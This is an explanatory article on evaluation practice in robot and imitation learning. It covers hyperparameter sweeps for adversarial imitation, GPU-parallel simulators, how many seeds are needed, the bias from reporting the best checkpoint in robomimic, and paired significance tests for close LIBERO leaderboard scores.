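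If a discriminator learns to recognise the agent's behaviour with near certainty, it gives almost the same low score to everything the agent does, and the scores don't show which attempts came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour. Regularisers reduce this problem by constraining the discriminator. The best known in adversarial imitation is the gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between similar inputs, so that behaviour that is nearly right scores higher than behaviour that is entirely wrong.

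A low learning rate can also restrain the discriminator by making it improve more slowly. Without a regulariser, performance rose significantly as the discriminator's learning rate fell. The best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent's own reinforcement learning. With the gradient penalty, the discriminator's learning rate mattered much less.

Suppose two groups test the gradient penalty by switching it on and off. One uses the same learning rate for the discriminator as for the agent and finds that the penalty helps a great deal. The other sets the discriminator's rate 100 times lower and finds that the penalty helps little. Both groups ran the experiment correctly, but neither can tell from its own results why they disagree.

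Testing every combination is impossible, since 43 settings with only two options each already give about 9 trillion. Random sampling avoids this because each run provides evidence about all 43 settings at once, but detecting interactions between settings still takes many runs. If every configuration ran on all ten tasks, the main sweep contained about 25,000 configurations. For two settings with four options each, any particular pair of options appears in a sixteenth of them, or about 1,560. About 78 of these lie above the 95th percentile for that pair, enough to estimate it reasonably well. A sweep a hundredth the size would have about 16 configurations for each pair and, on average, less than one above the percentile.

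The 43 settings form 903 pairs, so even with a sample this large, some apparent interactions will be accidents. The results also depend on which options the team listed for each setting. The team sampled each regulariser's own settings at random too, which favours regularisers that work at almost any strength. But the ranking stayed the same when they gave each regulariser its best settings.

### Conclusions that changed

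In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis compared regularisers for the discriminator. According to Orsini and colleagues, they used a single configuration to conclude that the gradient penalty is necessary for good performance when the agent reuses old experience. The 2020 paper's appendix does vary the penalty's strength and the discount factor, but in separate searches.

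With the best settings from the main sweep, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant without any explicit regulariser. Regularisers did help on Humanoid and the hand tasks. On those tasks, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, did about as well as the gradient penalty. Both are standard in supervised learning, but the team had not seen either in earlier work on adversarial imitation. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights to limit how steeply its output can change, was slightly better overall.

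"Necessary" was therefore too strong, but the results don't show that a discriminator works well without any constraint. For the follow-up with 30 seeds, the team chose the best learning rate separately for each regulariser, and a very low rate probably has much the same effect as a regulariser.

Observation normalisation, which papers often mention only in passing, rescales each input number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that inputs such as joint angles and contact forces have similar ranges. It often had a much larger effect than the reward function or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could be harmful. Whether to normalise at all, and whether to calculate the scale from the demonstrations or from the agent's own experience, depended on the task. On Ant, normalisation also interacted strongly with the regulariser.

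This makes many published comparisons harder to interpret. If a new algorithm comes with its own program, and that program normalises observations while the older one doesn't, the new algorithm may win on Ant because of the normalisation rather than its central idea. The benchmark score can't distinguish between these causes, even when it is averaged over many seeds.

Starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning helped very little on most tasks, even though such a policy is much better than a random one. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began. The discriminator and the critic (the network that predicts future reward) both start with random weights, so the first updates push a good policy in arbitrary directions.

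### People are not trained agents

With the absorbing state, the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), performed best when trained agents gave the demonstrations, but GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), performed best when people gave them.

The two rewards differ greatly for unfamiliar behaviour. If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.001 that an action came from the demonstrator, AIRL's reward for that action is −6.9 and GAIL's is 0.001. As the probability approaches zero, AIRL's reward falls without limit, while GAIL's never drops below zero. AIRL therefore penalises the agent heavily for doing anything the demonstrator never did. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is harmful when the agent can't match the demonstrator exactly.

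In the door and hammer tasks, it may have been impossible for the agent to match the demonstrations exactly. The people who gave them could end the recording when they decided the task was finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. An agent that finished early had to keep acting until the episode ended, often in situations that the recordings didn't contain. Some recordings were also longer than 200 steps, so the agent would have had to move faster than the person.

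Other results fit this explanation. With human demonstrations, the discriminator worked better when it was given only states, whereas with trained agents, adding actions helped on most tasks. If the agent has to make the same movement as a person at a different speed, its actions will differ even when it passes through the same positions. Human demonstrations also needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that discriminators overfit more easily to individual people's habits than to those of trained agents.

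The study can't show how much of the difference comes from human behaviour rather than the recording method. People may pause to think or act differently in the same situation, and any human dataset will contain such behaviour. The mismatch in episode length, however, is specific to these recordings, and a trained agent that could end its own episodes might have caused the same problem. Some of the hammer demonstrations had such low scores that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed.

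Only two tasks, the door and the hammer, had usable human demonstrations, because the human dataset for the pen was a single long recording. Training more agents makes the results for those two tasks more precise, but only testing more tasks can show whether the results hold elsewhere. Orsini and colleagues say it is hard to draw general conclusions from two environments, but they do conclude that trained agents are a poor substitute for people. They also conclude that testing only on machine-made demonstrations may favour algorithms that do badly with human ones. Two tasks are enough to show that this can happen, but more would be needed to estimate how often.

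This affects most of the walker results, because their demonstrations also came from trained agents. People would have struggled to provide them, since a simulated Ant is hard to steer by hand.

### What half a million agents cost

The plots in the appendix of *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* come from 12-hour runs. At that rate, 500,000 agents would take 6 million machine-hours, or about 685 years on one machine. This is only a rough estimate, because the code and probably the hardware differ from Google's. Orsini and colleagues report that training ran two to three times faster when they changed the code to process several batches of data at once. Even at one hour per agent, the total would be 57 machine-years.

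Scoring the agents adds to this. Ten evaluations of 50 episodes each make 500 episodes per agent, which is half a million simulated steps for a walker that stays up. If every agent in the study was scored this way, the total was around 250 million episodes.

A university group with 20 machines would need 34 years to run the study if each agent took 12 hours, and almost three years if each took one hour. In practice, only a company or institute with thousands of machines can do this kind of work. Orsini and colleagues, all at Google, released their program, the raw results and a notebook for analysing them. Other researchers can use the results from the same half million agents to investigate new questions, but not to evaluate an algorithm invented later.

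Smaller studies can answer narrower questions. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gave each algorithm the same tuning budget on the MuJoCo walkers, then ran the best settings with several seeds. GAIL was still among the best, though a newer method, AdRIL, performed similarly with more demonstrations and was easier to tune.

Equal tuning budgets matter because tuning raises scores even when a method has no advantage. If scores across configurations follow a bell curve, the best of 13 is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A group that tries 13 configurations of its own method and one arbitrary configuration of an older method would see a large gain even if the two methods were identical. But a comparison with equal budgets still doesn't explain why one algorithm beats another, because the tuned algorithms also differ in their settings.

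For *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021), researchers trained every algorithm, including the older ones, on 1,000 sampled configurations per environment. They then chose the best value of each setting separately, judging by the better half of the runs. This is efficient but ignores interactions between settings. If a low learning rate works well only without a regulariser, for example, the separately chosen values may not work well together. Orsini and colleagues chose settings the same way for their 30-seed experiment. They acknowledged the risk but found that the combination performed well.

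### Thousands of robots on one chip

An ordinary simulator calculates one robot's next position on a general-purpose processor. It then sends the observation to a graphics processor (GPU), where the policy runs, and waits for an action. The GPU is slow at any single calculation but can do the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, and in this setup it spends much of its time idle.

A parallel simulator takes advantage of this by storing thousands of copies of the robot as rows of a large table and applying each step of the physics to all the rows together. The copies share one policy but are in different positions, so each step produces thousands of different experiences. The policy also runs and trains on the same GPU, so the data never has to leave it.

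People who build or use these simulators often quote the best case. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, mention speedups of up to 1,000 times. *CRAX*, a 2026 reinforcement-learning benchmark, advertises training up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. The speedup depends on how many copies of the simulation run at once, as its developers showed by running three tasks on the same machine in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark. With few copies, Safety-Gymnasium was faster, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX kept getting faster into the thousands of copies, reaching about 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid and about a million for simpler bodies. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium,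 depending on the task.

The developers ran all their experiments in two weeks on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. That speedup of about 25 times is at the bottom of the measured range, but it is still enough to make a large study practical.

CRAX is faster than Safety-Gymnasium, but its scores aren't comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores because its physics engine doesn't yet support some kinds of collision and its developers made several inherited tasks harder.

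Fast simulation also changes which algorithm is the practical choice, because needing fewer simulated steps is less of an advantage when each step takes almost no time. Orsini and colleagues judged algorithms by how well they learned from few steps, and by that standard PPO, which discards old experience after each update, was much worse than the three that reuse it. In CRAX, one 500-million-step run on a simple two-jointed arm took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC, which reuses experience. Their final performance was comparable across the four tasks tested.

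At 13 minutes per agent, training half a million agents would take about 12 years on one H100, and at 41 minutes about 39 years. Imitation learning would take longer because it also has to train a discriminator, as would bodies harder to control than a two-jointed arm. But a study a tenth the size of Google's would take eight H100s about two months at the faster rate, which is expensive for a university but no longer out of the question.

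### How many seeds are enough?

To measure how many seeds a comparison needs, CRAX used the extra speed to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks. The measurements cover reinforcement learning with a given reward, where the agent must also keep the number of unsafe events below a limit. Adversarial imitation might vary more between seeds, since its reward changes during training, and behavioural cloning might vary less.

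The table compares the CRAX developers' results with the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval. The second column gives the interval's half-width from the formula, in standard deviations between seeds. The third gives the half-width the developers measured, as a percentage of the average score.

| Seeds | Half-width by formula | Half-width measured in *CRAX* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | about 90% |
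| 3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.7 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | 0.5 | still about 30% on the hardest |

The interval narrows quickly at first because more seeds make the average steadier and also give a better estimate of how much seeds vary.

The developers describe the gains beyond five seeds as small and settled on ten. Whether five are enough depends on how close the methods are in performance. If the spread between seeds stayed the same, going from five seeds to 20 would narrow a 22% interval to about 8%. A 15% difference between two methods would be indistinguishable from variation between seeds with five seeds each, but detectable with 20.

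On the hardest tasks, the interval hardly narrowed beyond ten seeds because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. With only a few seeds, a researcher may see none of these failures and be too confident in the result. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time and may agree closely, while 20 runs will all succeed only 12% of the time. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the first three scores agreed so closely that the measured interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

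More seeds don't protect against badly chosen settings either, because they only make the estimates at those settings more precise. On Point Push, where the agent pushes a block to a goal, three PPO-based algorithms earned rewards of 25 to 34, behind another algorithm called FOCOPS. PPO has a setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. When the developers lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, all three algorithms rose to about 81 and overtook FOCOPS.

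### Faster practice, same demonstrations

Chirra and colleagues brought parallel simulation to adversarial imitation. They reported averages over 16 seeds, which would have been unusual a few years earlier. They also used the speed of parallel simulation to search automatically for a better reward function. A language model combined existing reward functions, including GAIL's and AIRL's, into new ones written as short pieces of code. They trained a policy to completion with each candidate and measured how far its behaviour was from the demonstrations. The best candidates became the starting point for the next round.

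They scored candidates by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the policy's distribution of states and actions would have to shift to match the demonstrator's. This measures imitation directly, unlike the usual walker score. The winning reward function did better than the established ones on walkers and small arcade games not used in the search.

Two of the older problems could still affect this result. Chirra and colleagues fixed the episode length on the walkers but not in the arcade games, where doing so made performance much worse. They ran the search on one of those games, so it may have favoured a reward that benefits from longer episodes. The demonstrations, ten per task and thinned to every 20th step, also all came from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues had found that the best reward can change when a person gives the demonstrations, so the reward the search found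 may not be the best one for human demonstrations. Faster simulation gives the agent more practice, but people still have to record their demonstrations in real time.

### Evaluating large robot policies

The simulator can be slower than the policy even when the policy is a vision-language-action model with billions of weights, far more than a walker's policy has. *vla-eval* measured this on LIBERO, a manipulation benchmark whose running time it cut from 14 hours to 18 minutes. A single copy of the simulator produced 11 observations per second, while the model, with 7 billion weights, could process 165 per second on an H100, even one at a time. With only one copy running, the model would have spent over 90% of its time waiting.

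Running 50 copies of the simulator raised its output to 365 observations per second, and processing observations in batches of 16 raised the model's capacity to 468 per second, so the two were nearly balanced. If the physics became 100 times faster, as in CRAX, the model would become the bottleneck, and evaluation would speed up by less than a third unless the group added more GPUs to run the model. The simulator is the slow part today mainly because most benchmarks run one copy at a time.

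The same approach ran 1,000 task sequences on CALVIN, another manipulation benchmark, in about 33 minutes, 16 times faster than before. On SimplerEnv, it ran 288 episodes in about eight and a half minutes, 12 times faster than before. The software's developers measured these speeds themselves.

Researchers are already using the extra capacity. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) ran 2,000 episodes per model on LIBERO and 10,030 on LIBERO-Plus. If the episodes are similar in length, the larger set would take about 70 hours one at a time and an hour and a half with the parallel setup.

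Quick evaluation also makes it practical to look for mistakes in the evaluation itself. *vla-eval* describes two such mistakes, found while reproducing published scores. Reading the robot's own position from the wrong source lowered one model's success rate on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%, and leaving out an undocumented cropping of the camera image lowered another model's score by about 3 points. The larger error is easy to notice when a published score exists, but a 3-point drop could be mistaken for a real difference between two methods.

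Parallel simulation saves much less compute in training than in evaluation, because most of these models learn by a form of behavioural cloning, which never runs the simulator. For the RoboTwin models that Ma and colleagues timed, even evaluation that took no GPU time would have saved only around a tenth of the total GPU-hours. With the same compute, a group with a faster simulator can therefore run many more rollouts of each trained policy, but hardly any more training seeds.

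## The robomimic study: choosing which checkpoint to report

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies for simulated robot arms, tested every checkpoint of each training run and reported the best one. They released their tasks, recordings and code as robomimic, which other researchers now use as a benchmark. They also tried the usual shortcut of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, and the policies chosen this way almost always failed. Testing every checkpoint avoids that mistake, but it takes thousands of rollouts, and reporting the best result overstates how well the policy works.

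### Two thousand rollouts per training run

The five simulated tasks are lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), passing a hammer from one arm to another (Transport), and assembling a small frame and hanging a tool on it (Tool Hang). People recorded the demonstrations by steering the simulated arms with smartphones. Most tasks have one set of 200 recordings by an experienced operator and another of 300 by six operators of mixed skill.

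Mandlekar and colleagues compared six algorithms. Three are forms of behavioural cloning: the plain version, a recurrent version that remembers recent observations, and one that first predicts a subgoal. Two use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings that include rewards. The sixth combines this approach with subgoals.

In the robomimic study, policies that received the objects' exact positions trained for 2,000 epochs of 100 updates each. The study tested each of these policies every 50 epochs with 50 rollouts, for a total of 40 tests and 2,000 rollouts per training run. Policies that used camera images had 30 tests, or 1,500 rollouts. The study took the highest success rate from each run and averaged these maxima over three seeds. The main comparison of position-based policies covered 11 datasets and required 198 training runs and 396,000 rollouts.

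Testing checkpoints throughout training is impractical on a physical robot. At two minutes per rollout, the tests for a single training run would take 67 hours. When the robomimic study repeated Lift, Can and Tool Hang on a real arm, it tested only the last checkpoint, 30 times. The simulated and physical scores therefore differ in how the policy was chosen as well as in where it ran.

The largest differences in the study don't depend on the choice of checkpoint. On Transport, using the experienced operators' recordings, recurrent cloning reached 71.3% and plain cloning 17.3%, while the two offline reinforcement learning methods reached 7.3% and 0%. But when two methods are only a few points apart, the choice of checkpoint can determine which one looks better.

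### Why the lowest error picks a bad checkpoint

In Kripner and Straka's chess task, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss never succeeded, and Mandlekar and colleagues found the same problem. For recurrent cloning on Square, with 30% of the recordings held out, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The choice was about as bad with 10% held out (84.0% against 7.3% on Square), so a shortage of validation data wasn't the cause.

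The loss was lowest after 100 to 300 epochs, and the best performance came much later. One likely reason is that the loss depends on the policy's confidence as well as its accuracy. These policies output a mixture of bell curves over possible actions. For a single bell curve with spread s, centred at a distance e from the demonstrator's action, the usual loss is, up to a constant,

ln s + e² / (2s²)

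Suppose further training reduces the error e from 0.10 to 0.08 and the spread s from 0.10 to 0.02. The loss rises from −1.8 to 4.1, even though the predicted action is closer to the demonstrator's. When Mandlekar and colleagues ran their policies, they replaced the learned spread with a tiny fixed one, so the overconfidence that raises the loss had almost no effect on what the robot did.

Cowling found a similar split in policies trained to remove noise added to demonstrations, as many current robot policies are. Their held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, so stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run there. The loss then rose, usually to between two and five times that value, while the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29%.

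Measuring the actions' error directly avoids this problem, but an average can still obscure the errors that matter most, as it did in CARLA. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) added noise to a trained policy that puts a lid on a box. A little noise throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points. Stronger noise, added only while the robot was aligning the lid, lowered it by 40 points. The average action error on demonstrations rose by about 2.5% in both cases.

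### How much the best checkpoint overstates

Choosing by rollouts avoids these problems, but the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 70% throughout the 40 tests. With 50 rollouts, each test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 40 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

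70 + 2.16 × 6.5 = 84%

An exact calculation that treats each rollout as a coin toss gives 83%. Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove the overestimate, because each seed's maximum is too high by about the same amount.

Reporting the maximum also makes results look more repeatable than they are. In this example, the best score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for a single test. The robomimic results show the same pattern. For recurrent cloning on Square, all three runs peaked at 42 successes out of 50, so the published score is 84.0 ± 0.0. The last checkpoints of the same runs scored 74.0 ± 7.5.

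Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score tends to give a better-than-average checkpoint. Suppose their true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With test noise of 6.5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.5²), or 8.2 points, and the best of 40 averages about 88%. Only 25/67 of the variance comes from differences in true success rate, so on average the same fraction of the best checkpoint's 18-point lead over the mean is real. Its true success rate would be about 77%, which is 7 points above an average checkpoint but 11 points below the published score.

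The table helps estimate how much of robomimic's gap between the last and best checkpoints is luck. It gives success rates in per cent for three ways of choosing a checkpoint, with 10% of the recordings held out. The last column uses the normal approximation to estimate the expected best score if every test in a run had the last checkpoint's success rate and results differed only by chance.

| Method and input | Task | Lowest validation loss | Last | Best | Best expected from chance |
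|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, positions | Square | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 80 |
| Plain cloning, positions | Transport | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 21 |
| Recurrent cloning, positions | Square | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 87 |
| Recurrent cloning, positions | Transport | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 | 74 |
| Plain cloning, images | Square | 20.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 59 |
| Plain cloning, images | Transport | 16.0 | 38.7 | 55.3 | 53 |
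| Recurrent cloning, images | Square | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| Recurrent cloning, images | Transport | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 73 |

The best score is below the chance estimate in five rows and about 3 points above it in the other three. Luck could therefore explain most of the difference between the last checkpoint and the best one, but not how poorly the checkpoints chosen by validation loss performed. The estimate is rough because early checkpoints are worse than later ones, so fewer than 40 had a real chance of scoring highest, and because each figure for the last checkpoint is uncertain by about 4 points.

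Mandlekar and colleagues noted that scores swung between tests even with 50 rollouts, which they considered a high number, and concluded that the policies were changing. But even if a policy's true success rate stayed at 70%, the difference between two 50-rollout tests would have a standard error of 9 points. Some of the swings are probably real, since Block and colleagues found large ones between neighbouring checkpoints on Walker2d, where both the policy and the simulator were deterministic. Testing a few of the robomimic checkpoints again with several hundred rollouts would have shown how much of the variation came from the policies and how much from chance.

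### Comparing papers that choose differently

The size of the bias depends on how often a group tests and how many rollouts it uses each time. For a policy that always succeeds 70% of the time, the normal approximation gives these expected scores:

| What the group reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, any number of rollouts | 70% |
| Best of 10 tests with 50 rollouts each | 80% |
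| Best of 40 tests with 50 rollouts each | 84% |
| Best of 40 tests with 500 rollouts each | 74% |

A group that uses ten times as many rollouts per test would report a score 10 points lower for an identical policy. The bias shrinks as success rates approach 100%, because luck can add less to a high score, so it distorts results on hard tasks more than on easy ones.

Much of the bias cancels when a study applies the same rule to every method, but not when it copies an older method's score from a paper that used a different rule. On Square, for example, recurrent cloning beats plain cloning on both the best checkpoint (84.0% against 78.7%) and the last (74.0% against 65.3%). But comparing recurrent cloning's last checkpoint with plain cloning's best would make plain cloning appear to win by almost 5 points.

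In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot learns better from a selected part of its demonstrations, and their result reversed when they changed how they evaluated it. On Square, keeping only the shortest 75% of the demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% when they reported the best checkpoint. They then evaluated the final checkpoints from the same three training seeds, using 200 rollouts for each and a different evaluation seed. Success was 79.5% with the selected demonstrations and 80.5% with the full set.

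All three things changed together, so it isn't clear how much of the 10-point gain came from choosing the best checkpoint. The full set's score rose, though no longer taking the maximum should have lowered it, so other noise must have played a part. With six seeds per condition, the final checkpoints scored 80.4% and 79.7%, so there is little reason to think that selecting by length helps.

The rule can also change which method wins. In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on household tasks with a simulated humanoid, running 100 episodes for each of 20 checkpoints per training run. On a plate-moving task, among the methods they trained three times, ACT scored highest when they took each run's best checkpoint, but Diffusion Policy scored highest when they averaged the last five. They used the last-five average for their main results because choosing the best checkpoint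 would have meant selecting and scoring policies on the same episodes.

Other papers still select checkpoints on the test episodes but disclose this or check its effect. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, keeps each policy's three best checkpoints and calls the results an "optimistic, best-observed estimate". *SOAR* (2026) selects checkpoints as earlier work did for its main table, then also reports results for final checkpoints on episodes not used for selection. There it still beat MP1, its closest rival, in all five task groups, including 70.9% against 63.6% on medium-difficulty tasks.

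A researcher who wants to keep the best checkpoint can remove the bias by testing that checkpoint again on new episodes and reporting only the second score. If choosing the checkpoint took 2,000 rollouts, another 200 would increase the total by 10% and be enough to estimate a 70% success rate to within about 6 percentage points.

### Choosing without rollouts

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make held-out error a better guide, so that researchers don't have to run every checkpoint. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures squared error only in the short stretches of each held-out demonstration where the robot grasps, inserts or aligns something. An AI agent watches the demonstrations and marks these stretches. The long movements between grasps dominate the average error but seldom decide the outcome, because a gripper can carry a bottle along many routes but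 must grasp it accurately. The method also combines overlapping predictions as the robot's software would, and allows for small differences in timing.

They compared this measure with the success rates of 27 vision-language-action policies in a simulator, using 240 rollouts for each policy. The rank correlation with success rate, ideally −1, was −0.87 for their measure and −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Restricting the ordinary error to the marked stretches, with no other change, improved its correlation to −0.78. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts, while the policy ranked best by their measure was the best of the 27, succeeding in 53.3%.

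Most of the 27 policies differed in architecture, size or training data. Only five were checkpoints of the same run, saved 20,000 updates apart, and their success rose steadily from 7.5% to 27.5%. Ordinary error also ranked those five perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can help compare different models, but it gives little evidence about choosing among late checkpoints with similar success rates.

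Results on a real robot were mixed. In eight comparisons of four policies each, the measure ranked the policies perfectly four times and in roughly the wrong order once. The failure came on a task where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. A policy can then do the task well but still have a high error because it moves differently from the person who recorded the held-out demonstrations. The measure also penalises any valid way of doing the task that the demonstrations don't contain.

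A strong correlation across varied policies can also arise because a third factor affects both the measure and success. For Cowling's policies, that factor was the number of demonstrations they were trained on, which ranged from 12 to 200. For ACT, the correlation between held-out action error and success was −0.88, almost the same as Huang and colleagues reported for their improved measure. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlation disappeared, as it did for the other policy types.

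Each of those policies had only about ten rollouts, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. Changing the training data had a larger effect, which the held-out error didn't reflect. When Cowling cut the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved, one type of policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, yet its held-out scores got slightly worse. The held-out recordings were cut in the same way, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Cowling concluded that action error is useful for deciding when to stop training, but not for choosing between seeds, types of model or checkpoints that have stopped improving. Only final checkpoints ran on the arm, so the experiment couldn't directly test how well action error works for choosing a checkpoint within a run.

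Kim and colleagues did test this. Their method, RACE, uses the variation among successful demonstrations in similar situations to estimate how much a prediction can acceptably differ from the demonstrator's action. A prediction within that tolerance scores 1, and larger deviations score less. RACE then multiplies the scores from the start of the demonstration up to each moment and averages these running products. This makes predictions after a serious mistake count for less, because the robot would no longer be in the situations that the recording shows.

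For example, in a ten-step demonstration, policy A might score 1 at every step except the third, where it scores 0.2, while policy B scores 0.9 throughout. The plain averages are 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B, so A ranks higher despite its serious mistake. Averaging the running products instead gives 0.36 for A and 0.59 for B, so RACE ranks B higher.

To find out which checkpoints were best, Kim and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated two-handed tasks with ten seeds each, saved 12 checkpoints per run and tested each checkpoint 200 times, for a total of 192,000 rollouts. The table compares RACE with validation loss when both used the same ten held-out demonstrations per task. In the last row, 0% means choosing the best checkpoint and 100% means choosing the worst.

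| Average over eight tasks | RACE | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with success | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Runs where the best checkpoint ranked first | 44% | 31% |
| Runs where the best checkpoint was in the top five | 95% | 75% |
| Success lost, as a share of the best-to-worst range | 8% | 24% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks, and the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap in every row. On two tasks, sorting cans and making coffee, validation loss gave up 98% and 70% of the range. On the other six, it gave up about 4% on average and RACE about 7%. RACE therefore helped mainly by avoiding occasional very poor checkpoints, and a group that tested only those six tasks would have preferred validation loss.

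Validation loss did far better on those six tasks than it had in robomimic. Kim and colleagues trained on 500 demonstrations per task, compared with 200 or 300 in robomimic, which may have made the loss start rising later. A researcher can't assume that validation loss will either work or fail on a new task.

RACE also has settings, such as how many similar situations to compare, and the results above use different settings for each task. When all tasks shared the same settings, the rank correlation across several kinds of held-out recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.69. A user who needs rollouts to find good settings for a new task saves fewer rollouts overall.

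Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 rollouts on a physical arm, 30 for each of 60 checkpoints, and RACE again ranked the checkpoints better than validation loss did. With 30 rollouts, the standard error of a success rate can be up to 9 percentage points, so the checkpoint that did best in those tests may not have been the best. RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, and it can't show whether a policy would recover from a mistake.

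The chosen policy therefore still has to run, but if the rollouts played no part in the choice, their success rate isn't inflated by selection. A group could also use RACE to shortlist five of 12 checkpoints, run each of the five 50 times, and test the best one on 200 new episodes. That takes 450 rollouts, compared with 800 if the group ran all 12 first. In a simulator this may save only minutes, but on a physical arm, at two minutes per rollout, it cuts the time from about 27 hours to 15.

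## The LIBERO leaderboard: how many reported gains are real

Research groups usually publish a new policy's success rate beside those of earlier policies and present any lead as progress. For robot arms, they do this most often on LIBERO, one of the simulated benchmarks that vla-eval made much faster to run. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO scores in March 2026 alone, and audited LIBERO and four other benchmarks. They found that the published scores aren't enough to prove most of the claimed improvements on LIBERO. They also built a small policy that can't read its instructions but still scores close to the best policies.

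### A crowded leaderboard

LIBERO contains 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *LIBERO*, the benchmark is meant for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot uses what it already knows to learn new tasks. Most researchers now instead train a vision-language-action model on four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and test it on the same 40 tasks. The official test runs 50 episodes per task from a fixed list of start states, or 500 per suite and 2,000 in total.

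Scores are now close to the maximum. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports averages of 75.1% and 76.5% for two policies from 2024, and between 96.7% and 98.1% for five from 2025 and 2026. Four of those five are separated by successive gaps of 0.2 points, each equal to four episodes in 2,000.

The "previous best" also depends on which policies a paper lists. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 97.4%, the highest "among the listed methods", although the policy X-VLA had already reached 98.1%.

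### Two scores, two possible verdicts

Suppose an old policy fails 15 of a suite's 500 episodes and a new one fails 10, so their scores are 97.0% and 98.0%. Both start from the same 500 states, so a researcher can compare them episode by episode. Only the episodes that one policy completes and the other fails help show which is better. If the policies were equally good, each of these episodes would be equally likely to favor either one.

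Jiang and colleagues use a paired test, which for a single suite is approximately

Z = L / √D

where L is the number of extra successes the new policy has and D is the number of episodes with different outcomes. The gain is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. (Their full version estimates the noise separately for each task, which barely changes the numbers here.)

If the new policy's 10 failures are all among the old policy's 15, the outcomes differ in five episodes, and the new policy succeeds in all five. Z is then 5 / √5, or 2.2, and the gain is significant. If the two policies never fail in the same episode, the outcomes differ in 25 episodes, and the new policy succeeds in 15 of them and the old policy in 10. Z is then 5 / √25, or 1.0, and the gain isn't significant. A fair coin lands heads in five out of five tosses 3% of the time, and in at least 15 out of 25 tosses 21%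 of the time.

A paper that reports only 97.0% and 98.0% doesn't show how much the two policies' failures overlap. They will overlap a lot if a few start states are hard for every policy, and very little if most failures are accidents. At success rates this high, a test that ignores the shared start states gives a Z of about 1.0 in either case, so it is about as weak as the paired test is when the failures overlap least.

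Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule. For n pairs of results, pairing changes the variance of the estimated difference by

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − (2/n) × Cov

where Cov is the covariance between the two results in a pair. Pairing therefore helps when the same conditions tend to be good or bad for both systems, and it does harm if conditions that suit one tend to hurt the other. Sharma's example is an economic simulation run on 22 shared seeds, with and without a basic income. The estimated change in a measure of inequality was −0.039 under both methods. The 95% interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing and from −0.052 to −0.027 with it, so only the paired analysis showed an effect.

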